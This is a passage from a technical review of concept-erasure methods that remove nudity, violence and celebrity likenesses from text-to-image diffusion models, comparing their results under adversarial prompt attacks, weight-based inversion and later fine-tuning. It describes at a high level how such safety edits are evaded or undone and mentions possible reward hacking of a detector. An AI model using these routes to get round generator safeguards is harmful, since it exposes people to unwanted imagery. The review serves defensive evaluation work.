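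Once the model is mostly safe, dividing by the standard deviation amplifies meaningless differences in the detector's output. Scores of 0.99, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.98 give advantages of 1, 1, −1 and −1, which push the model about as hard as a real difference would. This seems likely to encourage reward hacking late in training, although the paper does not test for it.

The generator is FLUX.1 Schnell, a flow-matching model, which like Stable Diffusion 3 predicts the difference between noise and image. For prompts that mention nudity, the reward is

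$$r_{\text{erase}} = n - 2s + \mathrm{CLIP}(x_0, c^+)$$

where $n$ and $s$ are a detector's scores for "neutral" and "sensitive", and $c^+$ is the same prompt without the nudity. For harmless prompts, a different reward applies:

$$r_{\text{keep}} = \mathrm{CLIP}(x_0, c) - 0.5\,\big(1 - \cos(x_0, x_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

The cosine measures how similar the new image's CLIP features are to those of a reference image $x_{\text{ref}}$ for the same prompt. Training switches between the two rewards at random. Harmless prompts become more frequent when a running average of the erasure reward is at least 0.7 and less frequent when it falls below 0.4.

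The method therefore doesn't require the developer to make paired images, but it still requires paired prompts, which GPT-4 wrote, and a set of harmless prompts with reference images.

The results for nudity depend heavily on the generator:

| Method and generator | Nudity detections on I2P | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| CGRU, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 743 → 40 | 31.34 → 30.27 | Not reported |
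| ForceForget, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 810 → 38 | 31.33 → 30.53 | 19.59 → 26.73 |
| FlowErase-RL, FLUX.1 Schnell | 602 → 53 | 31.33 → 32.57 | 21.98 → 21.27 |
| FlowErase-RL, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 743 → 29 | 33.11 → 28.35 | 34.86 → 56.38 |

The "before" figures for CGRU are from Stable Diffusion 1.4.

On FLUX.1 Schnell, the baselines left far more nudity, with 201 detections for DVE (which steers generation without training), 360 for EraseAnything and 419 for ESD. The better CLIP score is weak evidence that ordinary images improved, because the reward for harmless prompts includes CLIP similarity and some of those prompts come from COCO, the source of the test captions. Detections of male genitalia rose from 4 to 11, even though the total fell and detections of exposed female breasts dropped from 188 to 13. The counts for male genitalia are small, but the difference could mean that the detector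 supplying the reward is worse at recognising male nudity.

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the damage to ordinary images was severe, which *FlowErase-RL* attributes to the model's smaller size. But DUO removed nudity from the same model with almost no change in FID, so size cannot be the whole explanation. *FlowErase-RL* also lists reduced variety among its limitations, a predictable effect of maximizing a reward. Standard GRPO includes a KL penalty to limit this, but the paper's update formula omits it.

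### Putting a reward into a preference loss

A method can also combine pairs and scores. DUO uses NudeNet to check its pairs, while *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models* generates images and uses several reward models to simulate human preferences between them.

*Preference-Calibrated Optimization with Score-Level Distribution Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Model Unlearning*, presented at ICML 2026, describes POSDA, a method that constructs a reward directly measuring the unlearning goal and then treats unlearning as preference optimization. DPO and reward maximization have the same optimum, so switching between their losses need not change the goal.

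A known reward could also give the DPO loss a finite optimum, which it lacks when the safe image always wins. If the safe image's reward is higher by 2, training can aim for an 88% chance of it winning instead of certainty, which makes the best gap exactly 2. The word "calibrated" in the title suggests a similar approach, but the abstract does not specify the loss.

POSDA's second part, score-level distribution alignment, uses "score" in a different sense. In diffusion models, the score is the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable, and it is the predicted noise multiplied by a negative constant:

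$$s_\theta(x_t,t,c) = -\frac{\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)}{\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}}$$

Keeping the scores of two models alike therefore means keeping their noise predictions alike. DUO's output-preserving term does this only when the input is pure noise. It would also protect finer detail if it were applied at every noise level, provided that it covered only harmless content.

According to its abstract, POSDA achieves state-of-the-art erasure of objects, styles and unsafe content, with better preservation than existing methods. The abstract gives no figures and names no baselines, so it does not show whether POSDA improves on DUO or AlignGuard.

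### How reward scores compare with fixed pairs

Vysotskyi and colleagues cite DUO but do not test it, and neither *ForceForget* nor *FlowErase-RL* uses DUO or AlignGuard as a baseline. Kusumba, Patel and colleagues (2025) provide the closest thing to a fair comparison in *EraseFlow*. They retrained DUO on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tested it on the same prompts as their own methods.

EraseFlow uses generative flow networks, which learn to produce images with probability proportional to their reward instead of maximizing it. In two versions of the method, the reward is the image's match with a safe prompt minus its match with the unsafe one. One version applies the training condition to each denoising step, and the other applies it to the whole path. The final version has no scorer. It records the paths the model takes when prompted with "fully dressed" and trains the model to follow them when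 prompted with the word for nudity.

The table shows the share of prompts that still produced nudity. The MMA-Diffusion prompts, like Ring-A-Bell's, come from an automated attack.

| Method | I2P | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 93.66% | 59.49% | 55.2% |
| ESD | 13.30% | 13.92% | 11.00% |
| DUO | 16.90% | 20.25% | 35.90% |
| Reward, step by step | 8.3% | 6.39% | 14.1% |
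| Reward, whole path | 2.1% | 2.53% | 1.7% |
| EraseFlow (no scorer) | 2.80% | 0.00% | 0.60% |

Both reward versions blocked more nudity than DUO on all three sets. EraseFlow did about as well without a scorer, so the scorer does not seem to be the reason. EraseFlow also learns from a pair of prompts and no curated images, and in that respect it is closer to UCE than to DUO.

DUO may have done poorly partly because its setting was mild. It left FID at 18.93, compared with 18.92 for the unedited model, and the CLIP score at 26.36, compared with 26.38. EraseFlow lowered the CLIP score to 25.67 but improved FID to 17.93. A lower $\beta$ would probably have made DUO block more nudity and change ordinary images more. Training with the step-by-step reward became unstable, and the model eventually collapsed.

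Results from separate papers suggest a similar trade-off. In Patel and colleagues' test on Stable Diffusion 1.5, DUO reduced I2P detections by 93%, close to the 95% or 96% for the three reward methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5. But DUO lowered the CLIP score by only 0.4 on the 100-point scale, while the reward methods lowered it by 0.8 to 4.8. The papers used different detector settings and test captions, so only the large differences are meaningful.

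Fixed pairs also take less time to train on. Kusumba and colleagues trained DUO in 12 minutes, whereas CGRU took two to five hours on an H100 and Han and Li needed 12 GPU-hours. A developer could use both methods in turn, training on fixed pairs first and then running a detector on the new model's outputs. The developer could then use SDEdit to turn any remaining unsafe images into new pairs. This would keep the training data up to date while still specifying what each picture should preserve, but none of these papers tried it.

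## Testing whether the unsafe content is gone

A model that generates few unsafe images from ordinary prompts may still generate them for someone determined to get them. Ring-A-Bell, SneakyPrompt and MMA-Diffusion test for this by searching for wording that evades the erasure method. Concept Inversion and UnlearnDiffAtk use the model's weights instead, and Prompting4Debugging (P4D) uses the weights to find such wording.

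Researchers often test an edited model with prompts found by attacking the original model. This saves compute, but it doesn't search for the edited model's own weak points. A good result on reused prompts is therefore weaker evidence that the unsafe content is gone than a good result against an attack aimed at the edited model.

### DUO against wording and against weights

Park and colleagues tested DUO's nudity model with 95 Ring-A-Bell prompts, 200 SneakyPrompt prompts and Concept Inversion. They used existing prompts from the developers of the first two attacks, but ran Concept Inversion anew against each edited model. An image failed the test if NudeNet detected exposed female breasts, genitals or an anus.

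DUO's defence success rate was close to 90% against all three attacks, with a $\beta$ of 500 for the wording attacks and 250 for the weight-based one. At these settings it changed harmless images about as little as SPM, a 2023 eraser that trains a very small adapter from the concept's name. Its trade-off between resisting attacks and preserving harmless images was better than that of SPM, ESD or UCE. The ranking was the same under UnlearnDiffAtk and across training runs with four random seeds.

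At a 90% rate, one attempt in ten still succeeds. If attempts were independent, someone who tried ten times would have a 65% chance of getting at least one nude image. The 90% figure is also imprecise, because with 95 prompts and one image for each, sampling error alone is about six points either way.

For violence, DUO again offered a better trade-off than the three erasers, but it blocked less than it had for nudity, and the trade-off changed more steeply with $\beta$. The example images for violence use a $\beta$ of 500 under Ring-A-Bell and 1,000 under Concept Inversion, so the harder test was applied to the weaker edit, the reverse of the order for nudity. The weaker edit may have been used because a $\beta$ of 500 had already damaged everyday images.

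### What a corrupted image shows about removal

DUO's nudity model generated coherent images under Ring-A-Bell but corrupted ones under Concept Inversion. Park and colleagues take this as a sign that resisting an attacker who has the model's weights requires removing the internal features, not just bypassing them. The result fits that account, since a model without those features could not generate coherent images of nudity.

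The loss suggests another explanation, because DUO trains the model to make large errors on unsafe images without limiting how large they become. A network could meet that goal by recognising a half-formed nude figure and then predicting its noise badly. The output would be just as corrupted, but the features needed for recognition would remain, and further training might let the model use them to generate nudity again. Corrupted images alone therefore can't show whether those features are gone. A more informative test would be to count the training steps needed to bring nudity back and compare that with the number needed to teach it to a model that never saw any.

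A model that cannot draw anything passes every test of this kind. Yin, Tian and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* with S-GRACE, an eraser that trains only the text encoder, on adversarial inputs found throughout training. When they removed either of two terms that restrain the edit, the success rate of UnlearnDiffAtk fell to zero, but the CLIP score also fell to about 16, from 31 for the unedited model, and FID rose to around 90. They call such a model "trivially robust". DUO's nudity model does not have this problem, because its FID on everyday captions barely changed.

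With its restraints in place, S-GRACE blocked most attempts to generate nudity. Averaged over ordinary prompts and three attacks, 8.8% of attempts succeeded, compared with 48.8% for ESD. But Yin and colleagues acknowledge that S-GRACE remains vulnerable to Concept Inversion, which they list as CCE. S-GRACE leaves the layers that generate the image unchanged, while DUO changes them. This contrast is some of the best evidence that changing those layers matters, although it comes from two papers with different set-ups.

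### AlignGuard under four attacks

Liu and colleagues applied four attacks to CoProV2's test prompts, which cover all seven of AlignGuard's categories. The table gives the inappropriate probability, with the scores for the unaltered prompts in the first column of numbers.

| Model | Unaltered prompts | MMA-Diffusion | Ring-A-Bell | SneakyPrompt | P4D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
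| ESD-u | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| AlignGuard | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

AlignGuard scores far lower than ESD-u under every attack, but it already did on the unaltered prompts. MMA-Diffusion, SneakyPrompt and P4D barely changed ESD-u's score. MMA-Diffusion and P4D lowered the unedited model's score, perhaps because innocent-looking wording is also less explicit. The results for these three attacks therefore mostly repeat the gap on the unaltered prompts.

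Ring-A-Bell, the most informative attack, weakened ESD-u much more than AlignGuard. It nearly doubled ESD-u's score, while AlignGuard's rose only from 0.07 to 0.12. Compared with the unedited model on the same prompts, AlignGuard removed 86% of the unsafe images on unaltered prompts and 82% under attack, while ESD-u's reduction fell from 57% to 36%. The comparison included no attack like Concept Inversion, which corrupted DUO's images.

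### The same pairs for every preference loss

The attack results for DUO and AlignGuard are not comparable. Patel and colleagues made the fairest comparison, using the same SDEdit pairs for every preference method. They counted NudeNet detections on six sets of prompts not used in training: I2P, P4D, Ring-A-Bell, SneakyPrompt and two sets from MMA-Diffusion. The generators were few-step models run for four steps without guidance.

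The comparison also includes several erasure methods that don't use preferences. One is concept ablation, a 2023 method that trains the model to treat an unwanted name as a broader term, such as treating an artist's name as "painting". The comparison uses only AlignGuard's loss, without its seven merged adapters.

| Method | DreamShaper V8: fall in detections | DreamShaper V8: LPIPS | SD-Turbo: fall in detections | SD-Turbo: LPIPS |
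|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 70% | 0.192 | 39% | 0.077 |
| ESD-u | 79% | 0.274 | 96% | 0.479 |
| Concept ablation | 95% | 0.341 | 28% | 0.338 |
| FADE | 98% | 0.413 | 83% | 0.110 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 92% | 0.077 | 93% | 0.157 |
| DUO | 90% | 0.054 | 89% | 0.084 |
| AlignGuard | 93% | 0.101 | 98% | 0.137 |
| CePU | 96% | 0.083 | 99% | 0.079 |

On DreamShaper V8, all four preference methods removed more nudity than UCE or ESD-u and changed harmless images much less. Concept ablation and FADE removed at least as much nudity as the preference methods but changed harmless images more, with LPIPS scores of 0.34 and 0.41, compared with 0.05 to 0.10 for the preference methods in the table. Their images also matched harmless prompts less well. The CLIP score on those prompts fell from 0.306 to 0.283 for concept ablation and 0.286 for FADE, while the preference methods stayed at 0.303 or 0.304.

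On SD-Turbo, UCE and CePU changed harmless images by almost the same amount, but UCE removed 39% of detections while CePU removed 99%. ESD-u removed 96% only by damaging the model, whose CLIP score fell from 0.313 to 0.259.

The other erasers' results were erratic. Concept ablation, for example, went from 95% on one model to 28% on the other. Their developers designed them for slower generators that usually run with guidance, and the usual settings may not suit few-step models. The comparison is therefore fair among the preference methods but probably favors them over the other erasers. CePU also has the advantage of being the researchers' own method.

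The totals for DreamShaper V8 also hide a large difference between the prompt sets:

| Method | Detections on the two MMA-Diffusion sets | Detections on the other four sets |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 1,792 | 1,328 |
| UCE | 457 | 465 |
| ESD-u | 264 | 384 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 233 | 27 |
| DUO | 266 | 35 |
| AlignGuard | 184 | 33 |
| CePU | 112 | 18 |

On the prompt sets other than MMA-Diffusion, the preference methods removed at least 97% of the detections, compared with 71% for ESD-u and 65% for UCE. On MMA-Diffusion, DUO did no better than ESD-u. Kusumba and colleagues also found that DUO did worst on MMA-Diffusion when they tested it on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and that ESD did better there. Because two groups found this weakness on different generators, it is less likely to be an accident of one set-up. It did not recur on SD-Turbo, where DUO's remaining detections were spread more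 evenly across the prompt sets.

Training on images therefore removes much more nudity than erasing through the prompt does, for the same change to harmless images. The removal also holds up better against most prompts written to get around it, but it does not make the model safe against all of them.

ESD-u and the preference methods both leave the cross-attention layers untrained, so the choice of layers cannot explain the gap between them, but the training data might. ESD-u normally learns from one word, while the preference pairs came from 800 prompts, and Pham and colleagues have shown that more varied prompts improve keyword erasers. Some of the preference methods' advantage may therefore come from varied prompts rather than from training on images. Running ESD-u with the same 800 prompts would show how much.

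### Recent methods without preference training

Two methods from late 2026 approach the problem through the prompt and use no image pairs. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *RASteer*, leave the weights alone and change the model's internal activations while it generates. They first run the model on pairs of prompts with and without the unwanted concept, and take the average difference in the cross-attention output as a direction $f$ of length 1. They find the directions of the concepts they want to keep in the same way. Let $f_{\text{shared}}$ be the part of $f$ that lies within the space of those directions, and let $o$ be its squared length. The method removes most of the shared part,

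$$d \propto f - (1-o)\,f_{\text{shared}}$$

and rescales $d$ to length 1. At each patch of the picture it then changes the activation $a$ to

$$a' = a - \kappa\,\max(d\cdot a,\,0)\,d$$

where $\kappa$ sets the strength. If a fifth of $f$'s squared length is shared, the formula removes 80% of the shared part. If nine tenths is shared, it removes only 10%, because removing everything would leave too little of the original direction to erase the target.

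*HOSE* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) edits the weights with a formula, as UCE does, but only along directions in which the text vectors of ordinary captions hardly vary. Ordinary captions should therefore produce almost the same output as before. The limit on the edit is strict in early layers, which handle texture and edges, and looser in deep layers. With the looser limit in every layer, the edit left 54 detections on I2P instead of 116, but FID rose from 34.87 to 40.28.

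The papers use different generators, detector settings and harmless prompts. UCE appears in all of them and gives a rough common reference:

| Method and generator | I2P detections | UCE's I2P detections | LPIPS | UCE's LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RASteer, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 612 → 13 | 612 → 130 | 0.304 | 0.618 |
| HOSE, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 560 → 116 | 560 → 159 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| DUO, DreamShaper V8 | 744 → 12 | 744 → 112 | 0.054 | 0.192 |
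| CePU, DreamShaper V8 | 744 → 4 | 744 → 112 | 0.083 | 0.192 |

RASteer matches DUO's 98% reduction in nudity on ordinary I2P prompts without image pairs or a preference loss, so neither is necessary for a reduction that large. UCE's LPIPS is about three times as high on Stable Diffusion 1.4 as on DreamShaper V8, so raw LPIPS values are a poor basis for comparing results across papers. Relative to UCE, DUO changed harmless images less than RASteer did. That comparison is fragile, though, because on SD-Turbo DUO changed them slightly more than UCE did.

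The larger difference is practical. RASteer acts during generation, so, like DyME, it offers little protection once the weights are public.

HOSE's 79% reduction is less impressive than it looks. It cut detections of exposed female breasts from 236 to 56, while ESD left 28 and UCE 38 in the same test. HOSE's lower total comes mostly from fewer detections of male chests, armpits and buttocks. It did better on adversarial prompts. On Ring-A-Bell prompts, it cut detections from 231 to 19, while ESD left 46 and UCE 73. On P4D prompts, it cut them from 70 to 19, while RECE, a 2024 extension of UCE that repeats the edit over several rounds, left 14.

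Violence was harder for HOSE to remove, as it was for DUO. Classifiers flagged 20% of images from Ring-A-Bell prompts as harmful after the edit, down from 44%. Wei and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that violence has no fixed visual form, so its traces are spread over many directions. The second is that their edit changes only how the model processes the text, and later layers may keep enough of the concept to rebuild it. Park and colleagues raised a similar objection to prompt-based erasers, of which HOSE is one.

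S-GRACE shows the same order of difficulty, with average attack success rates of 8.8% for nudity, 22.5% for violence and 50.7% for illegal activity. DUO, HOSE and S-GRACE change different parts of the model, yet all did worse on violence than on nudity, so the difficulty probably depends more on the concept than on the choice between words and images.

### Whether removal survives later fine-tuning

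Developers who download an open model often fine-tune it on their own images. Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025), in *SPQR*, tested whether this undoes safety training even when the new images are harmless. They took eleven erased versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, fine-tuned each on ordinary captioned photographs, and measured the change $\Delta_h$ in a harmfulness score that runs from 0 to 100. Their robustness score is

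$$R = \frac{1}{1+e^{\Delta_h}}$$

so a higher score means that less unsafe content returned. The table shows five of the eleven. AdvUnlearn is an eraser that trains against simulated attacks, and MACE merges adapters, as AlignGuard does.

| Eraser | After full fine-tuning | After fine-tuning with LoRA | Full fine-tuning, Ring-A-Bell prompts | Full fine-tuning on non-English captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
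| RECE | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.727 | 0.740 |
| UCE | 0.942 | 0.819 | 0.384 | 0.571 |
| ESD | 0.684 | 0.950 | 0.020 | 0.291 |
| MACE | 0.657 | 0.670 | 0.726 | 0.756 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.159 | 0.087 | 0.011 | 0.138 |

The ranking is more useful than the scores. Under the published formula, a model whose safety does not change scores 0.5, and AdvUnlearn's 0.159 corresponds to a rise in harmfulness of less than two points out of 100. Such a small rise is hard to reconcile with the "safety collapse" that Alam and colleagues describe, so either the damage was small or they calculated the scores differently.

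In the tests by Yin and colleagues, RECE surprisingly held up far better than AdvUnlearn under fine-tuning, even though attacks succeeded against RECE 40% of the time and against AdvUnlearn 16%. Resistance to attack is evidently a different property from resistance to fine-tuning. UCE also held up well, although it leaves the model's ability to draw unsafe content intact, presumably because fine-tuning on ordinary captions does little to change what an unsafe word maps to. Surviving fine-tuning is therefore not evidence that the visual features are gone.

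Developers who check only image quality may not notice that unsafe content has returned. In the same experiments, FID improved for all eleven erasers after fine-tuning and the CLIP score did not fall for any of them, so the update would appear to have worked.

A small amount of fine-tuning can bring back erased content. *Unstable Unlearning* (2024) used MACE to erase ten celebrities from a model and then fine-tuned it with LoRA. The celebrities reappeared at a rate of 16% after 1,000 steps on 50 images, and at a rate of 12% after only 20 steps on 250 images. Larger datasets and longer training brought back more. In another example, a model that had lost the ability to draw cars drew one after fine-tuning when prompted for an airplane, so users may see an erased concept even if they never mention it.

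An attacker with the weights can also fine-tune on the unwanted content. *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (2024) found that erased models could relearn the concept this way, including models hardened against attacks.

Neither DUO nor AlignGuard is among the eleven methods in *SPQR*. The closest evidence for a preference method is the distillation test by Patel and colleagues, which DUO's edit survived. But distillation is a mild test, because the new model learns to imitate the edited one. Fine-tuning on beach photographs or classical sculpture, which Alam and colleagues mention as harmless data a developer might use, would be a much harder test. Such pictures contain many of the features DUO trains the model to avoid.

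## Testing whether only the intended visual features are removed

Park and colleagues reason that the two images in a pair differ only in the unsafe concept, so training on them should leave unrelated concepts unaffected. Real pairs match less closely than this assumes. Even with perfect pairs, training could affect unrelated concepts, because the argument covers only what appears in the images.

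### Content that is in neither image

The opposing updates cancel for content that both images share, such as the woman and the forest in the earlier example. They offer no such protection to content that appears in neither image. Let $z$ be a third image, perhaps a plate of chips with ketchup, and let $E$ be the noise-prediction error. One small gradient step on a pair changes the error on $z$ by roughly

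$$\eta\,w\,\nabla E(z)\cdot\big[\nabla E(x^-) - \nabla E(x^+)\big]$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $w$ is the gradient weight from the DPO loss. Suppose the unsafe image shows a bleeding man and the safe one shows the same man unhurt. If the network draws ketchup with many of the weights it uses for blood, the gradient for $z$ overlaps more with the unsafe image's gradient than with the safe one's. The product is then positive, and the model gets worse at drawing ketchup. A perfect pair spares ketchup only if the network draws it with largely different weights.

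Park and colleagues acknowledge that unlearning visual features may affect other concepts that look very similar. They suggest including such concepts in the pairs but leave this to future work. It could help because features shared by both images mostly cancel in the formula. If the unhurt man had ketchup on his shirt, for example, red liquid would contribute to both gradients.

### Red foods and clothed people

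To measure the problem, Park and colleagues removed violence from a model and then generated images of ketchup, tomato sauce and strawberry jam, which resemble blood. They also removed nudity and generated images of men and women. For each subject, they used LPIPS to compare 128 images with the original model's.

UCE changed the pictures considerably, scoring 0.38 for tomato sauce, 0.42 for jam, 0.51 for ketchup, 0.31 for men and 0.42 for women. Other scores for red foods include 0.58 for ESD, 0.11 for SPM, and, for DUO, 0.18 with its setting for prompt attacks and 0.28 with its setting for attackers who have the model's weights.

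Park and colleagues conclude that DUO preserves similar-looking concepts well compared with existing methods. The scores support this for ESD and UCE, but SPM, which learns from the concept's name, has a lower score than either of DUO's. Comparisons between single foods are imprecise, since UCE's scores differ by 0.13 from one food to another. Still, the test gives no evidence that training on images preserves similar-looking concepts better than every method that uses the concept's name.

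The test also has no control, such as mustard, a food that doesn't look like blood. DUO's violence edit changes ordinary pictures too, so a score of 0.18 for a red food could reflect general drift rather than the removal of blood. LPIPS cannot settle this because it does not distinguish between a different bottle of ketchup and ketchup that has turned brown.

The choice of subjects also makes the test easier. Of the four concepts that DUO's violence model covers, only blood has look-alikes in the test. For guns and suffering, nobody checked whether the model could still draw a water pistol or a guest crying at a wedding. For nudity, the test uses clothed men and women, who are close to what the safe training images show, so the loss trains the model to draw them. Swimmers, wrestlers and marble statues would be a harder test.

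### Other faces after removing one

Celebrities are a more demanding test because faces resemble each other closely and a classifier can check whether each one is still recognisable. In the identity test described earlier, Patel and colleagues removed Angelina Jolie and generated 64 images of each of four other actors: Gal Gadot, Scarlett Johansson, Bradley Cooper and Jake Gyllenhaal. They repeated the test with Brad Pitt as the target.

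The table gives results for DreamShaper V8, including the preference methods mentioned earlier and SAFREE, which changes the prompt's vectors and needs no training. LPIPS compares portraits of unnamed people before and after the removal of Jolie.

| Method | Recognition of the four others, Jolie removed | Recognition of the four others, Pitt removed | LPIPS, Jolie removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 68% | 68% | 0 |
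| ESD-u | 2% | 7% | 0.210 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 9% | 25% | 0.100 |
| ESD-x | 20% | 21% | 0.108 |
| FADE | 23% | 40% | 0.065 |
| UCE | 26% | 27% | 0.235 |
| DUO | 26% | 28% | 0.035 |
| AlignGuard | 33% | 47% | 0.060 |
| SAFREE | 45% | 55% | 0.258 |
| CePU | 55% | 59% | 0.029 |

None of the edited models produced a recognisable Jolie in 64 images, but DUO also lost more than 60% of the recognisable images of the other actors, exactly as many as UCE. This result most clearly contradicts the prediction that only the targeted features disappear.

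LPIPS barely reflects the damage. DUO's score is about a seventh of UCE's, yet the two methods preserved the other actors equally well. This is probably because the safe training images show portraits of unnamed people, so DUO changes such portraits very little. A trade-off curve that plots blocked images against 1 − LPIPS can therefore make an edit look much more selective than it is. The same could be true of the nudity results, where the harmless test prompts are general web captions.

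SAFREE works entirely through the prompt, but it preserved the other actors better than any preference method except CePU. ESD-x, which changes only cross-attention, also did better than ESD-u. Celebrities are probably the best case for prompt-based methods, because a name identifies one person almost perfectly, while no single word covers every description of nudity. Different names can also be easy to separate even when the same weights generate the faces.

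The design of the pairs may explain part of the loss. In every pair, the unsafe image shows a famous face and the safe one shows an anonymous face. A model can meet the training objective either by learning to avoid Jolie's features or by learning to prefer anonymous faces in general, which would make the other actors unrecognisable too. Using other celebrities in the safe images would remove this shortcut, but Patel and colleagues did not try it. They also report only an average over the four actors, so it isn't clear whether removing Jolie mainly affected the two women.

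A higher $\beta$ preserves the other actors but brings back the target:

| Method and $\beta$ | Recognition of Jolie | Recognition of the four others |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 61% | 68% |
| DUO, 250 | 0% | 26% |
| DUO, 500 | 30% | 60% |
| AlignGuard, 250 | 0% | 33% |
| AlignGuard, 500 | 20% | 61% |
| CePU, 250 | 0% | 32% |
| CePU, 500 | 0% | 51% |
| CePU, 1,000 | 0% | 55% |

At a $\beta$ of 500, DUO is somewhat selective, halving recognition of Jolie while reducing recognition of the others by only about an eighth. It is less selective when it removes her completely. A value between 250 and 500 might do better, but Patel and colleagues did not test one. CePU removed her at all three settings, so an even higher $\beta$ might have preserved more of the others.

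CePU's retention term uses portraits of unnamed people rather than other celebrities, so its result does not come simply from training on the test subjects. Its lead is smaller on DreamShaper V7, where, at a $\beta$ of 500, it left Jolie recognisable in 5% of images and the other actors in 43%. FADE removed her completely and also left the other actors recognisable in 43%.

A small change in a face can make the classifier fail even when a person would still see the likeness. A recognition rate of 0% therefore does not guarantee that nobody would recognise Jolie, and the classifier may exaggerate the damage to the others.

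### Dog breeds and the nearest neighbours

*Fine-Grained Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion-based Foundation Models* (2025) introduced FADE, which erases one narrow class, such as a breed of dog, while trying to keep the classes closest to it. During training, FADE takes account of the five classes most similar to the target. The paper tested it on collections of dogs, flowers and birds. Across the 100 classes nearest to each target, a classifier still recognised more than 75% of the images, including those of classes not used in training.

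Among the ten nearest classes, accuracy fell as similarity to the target rose, even though the most similar classes were among the five that FADE tries to protect. The gradient formula predicts this pattern, which shows that a protective term reduces the overlap between similar concepts but does not eliminate it.

Patel and colleagues compared CePU with FADE by removing German Shepherds from DreamShaper V8 and checking five similar breeds. The table shows how often a classifier recognised each breed.

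| Breed | Unedited model | FADE | CePU |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Shepherd (target) | 98.4% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Malinois | 35.2% | 22.4% | 35.0% |
| Norwegian Elkhound | 61.8% | 58.2% | 57.8% |
| Labrador Retriever | 98.2% | 96.0% | 96.0% |
| Rottweiler | 100% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Golden Retriever | 100% | 100% | 100% |

CePU averages 77.8% over the five breeds and FADE averages 75.3%, and essentially all of the difference comes from the Malinois. The Malinois comparison matters most because that breed looks the most like a German Shepherd. But the unedited model drew a recognisable Malinois only about a third of the time, and one target breed is a small sample.

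This result provides little evidence about image pairs, because CePU uses no pairs for objects and its retention images appear to include the five test breeds. It better supports Park and colleagues' suggestion that training should include similar concepts.

DUO's results on the ten Imagenette classes also suggest that the target's similarity to other concepts matters more than training on matched pairs. Patel and colleagues trained DUO on these classes without safe images, and recognition of the other classes fell only from 62.2% to 61.7%, though the target was still recognisable in 14.5% of images. Training DUO on matched pairs to remove a celebrity did far more damage to images of other celebrities. Two faces share many more features than a golf ball and a church do. The two tests also used different values of $\beta$, so the comparison is only suggestive.

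### Adapters that work outside their own category

AlignGuard's separate adapters provide another way to check what training removes. If each adapter removed only the features of its own category, it should have much less effect on the other six. Before merging the seven adapters, Liu and colleagues tested each one on every category. The table gives the inappropriate probability in each category.

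| Test category | Unedited model | Own adapter | Average of the other six | Best single adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.18 | Hate (0.11) |
| Harassment | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.18 | Illegal activity (0.14) |
| Violence | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.22 | Violence (0.16) |
| Self-harm | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.21 | Hate (0.16) |
| Sexual content | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.18 | Hate (0.11) |
| Shocking content | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.19 | Harassment (0.16) |
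| Illegal activity | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.17 | Hate (0.11) |

The adapter trained on a given category was the best at reducing it in only two of the seven cases. For example, the adapter trained on hate reduced the sexual content score to 0.11, compared with 0.16 for the adapter trained on sexual content. On average, the score fell from 0.51 to 0.16 with the matching adapter and to 0.19 with one trained on another category, so more than nine tenths of the reduction did not depend on training with the matching category.

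Liu and colleagues attribute this to overlap between the categories. Violence and self-harm both involve blood, so an adapter that removes blood helps with both. They also suggest that hateful prompts may contain sexual slurs, which could explain the hate adapter's effect on sexual content. But if shared words cause that effect, the adapter has learned something about prompts as well as visual features.

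Alternatively, every adapter may learn to make images more harmless in general. CoProV2's safe prompts are deliberately positive, so the safe images may be brighter, friendlier and calmer than the unsafe ones in all seven categories. An adapter that learned this difference would work in all of them. The hate adapter's broad success fits this explanation, since hate has no fixed appearance and making a hostile scene friendly would help with most kinds of harm.

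Shared features such as blood must explain some of the effect, but probably not all of it. The adapter for sexual content reduced the rate of flagged images of illegal activity from 0.44 to 0.19, and it is hard to name a visual feature common to both categories that would account for a drop of more than half. AlignGuard's lower accuracy on actions and the human raters' slight preference for its harmless images also fit a general shift towards pleasant pictures.

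Both explanations predict fewer flagged images for unsafe prompts, but harmless, gloomy prompts could distinguish them. A model that has lost only the ability to draw blood and bare skin should still draw a funeral in the rain as before, while one shifted toward pleasant scenes in general might brighten the sky or make the mourners smile. Another check would be to train an adapter on pairs of harmless images, with the more cheerful image preferred. If that adapter also halved the number of flagged images, much of AlignGuard's effect would have little to do with harmful features.

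A general shift may be welcome to a developer who only wants fewer harmful images, and it could help with harms missing from the training data. But it is evidence against the claim that paired training removes only what distinguishes safe from unsafe content, and it would make the generator less useful to anyone illustrating a war memorial or a crime novel.

### What the automatic judges can detect

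All these conclusions depend on classifiers, and each classifier detects only certain things. NudeNet detects body parts from a list, which makes it suitable for testing whether nudity has been removed. It doesn't use context, so it can flag a breastfeeding mother and pass a sexual scene in which everyone is dressed. It also doesn't measure whether the person in a safe image still has the right face, age or pose.

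DUO's judge for violence is less precise, because the question Park and colleagues asked GPT-4o covers any image that might cause anxiety. A dark corridor could cause anxiety without containing any violence, and a cheerful picture would usually pass. A model could therefore score well by generating more comforting images in general, which DUO's safe prompts for violence also describe. A high defence success rate on this question is poor evidence that DUO removed blood or guns specifically.

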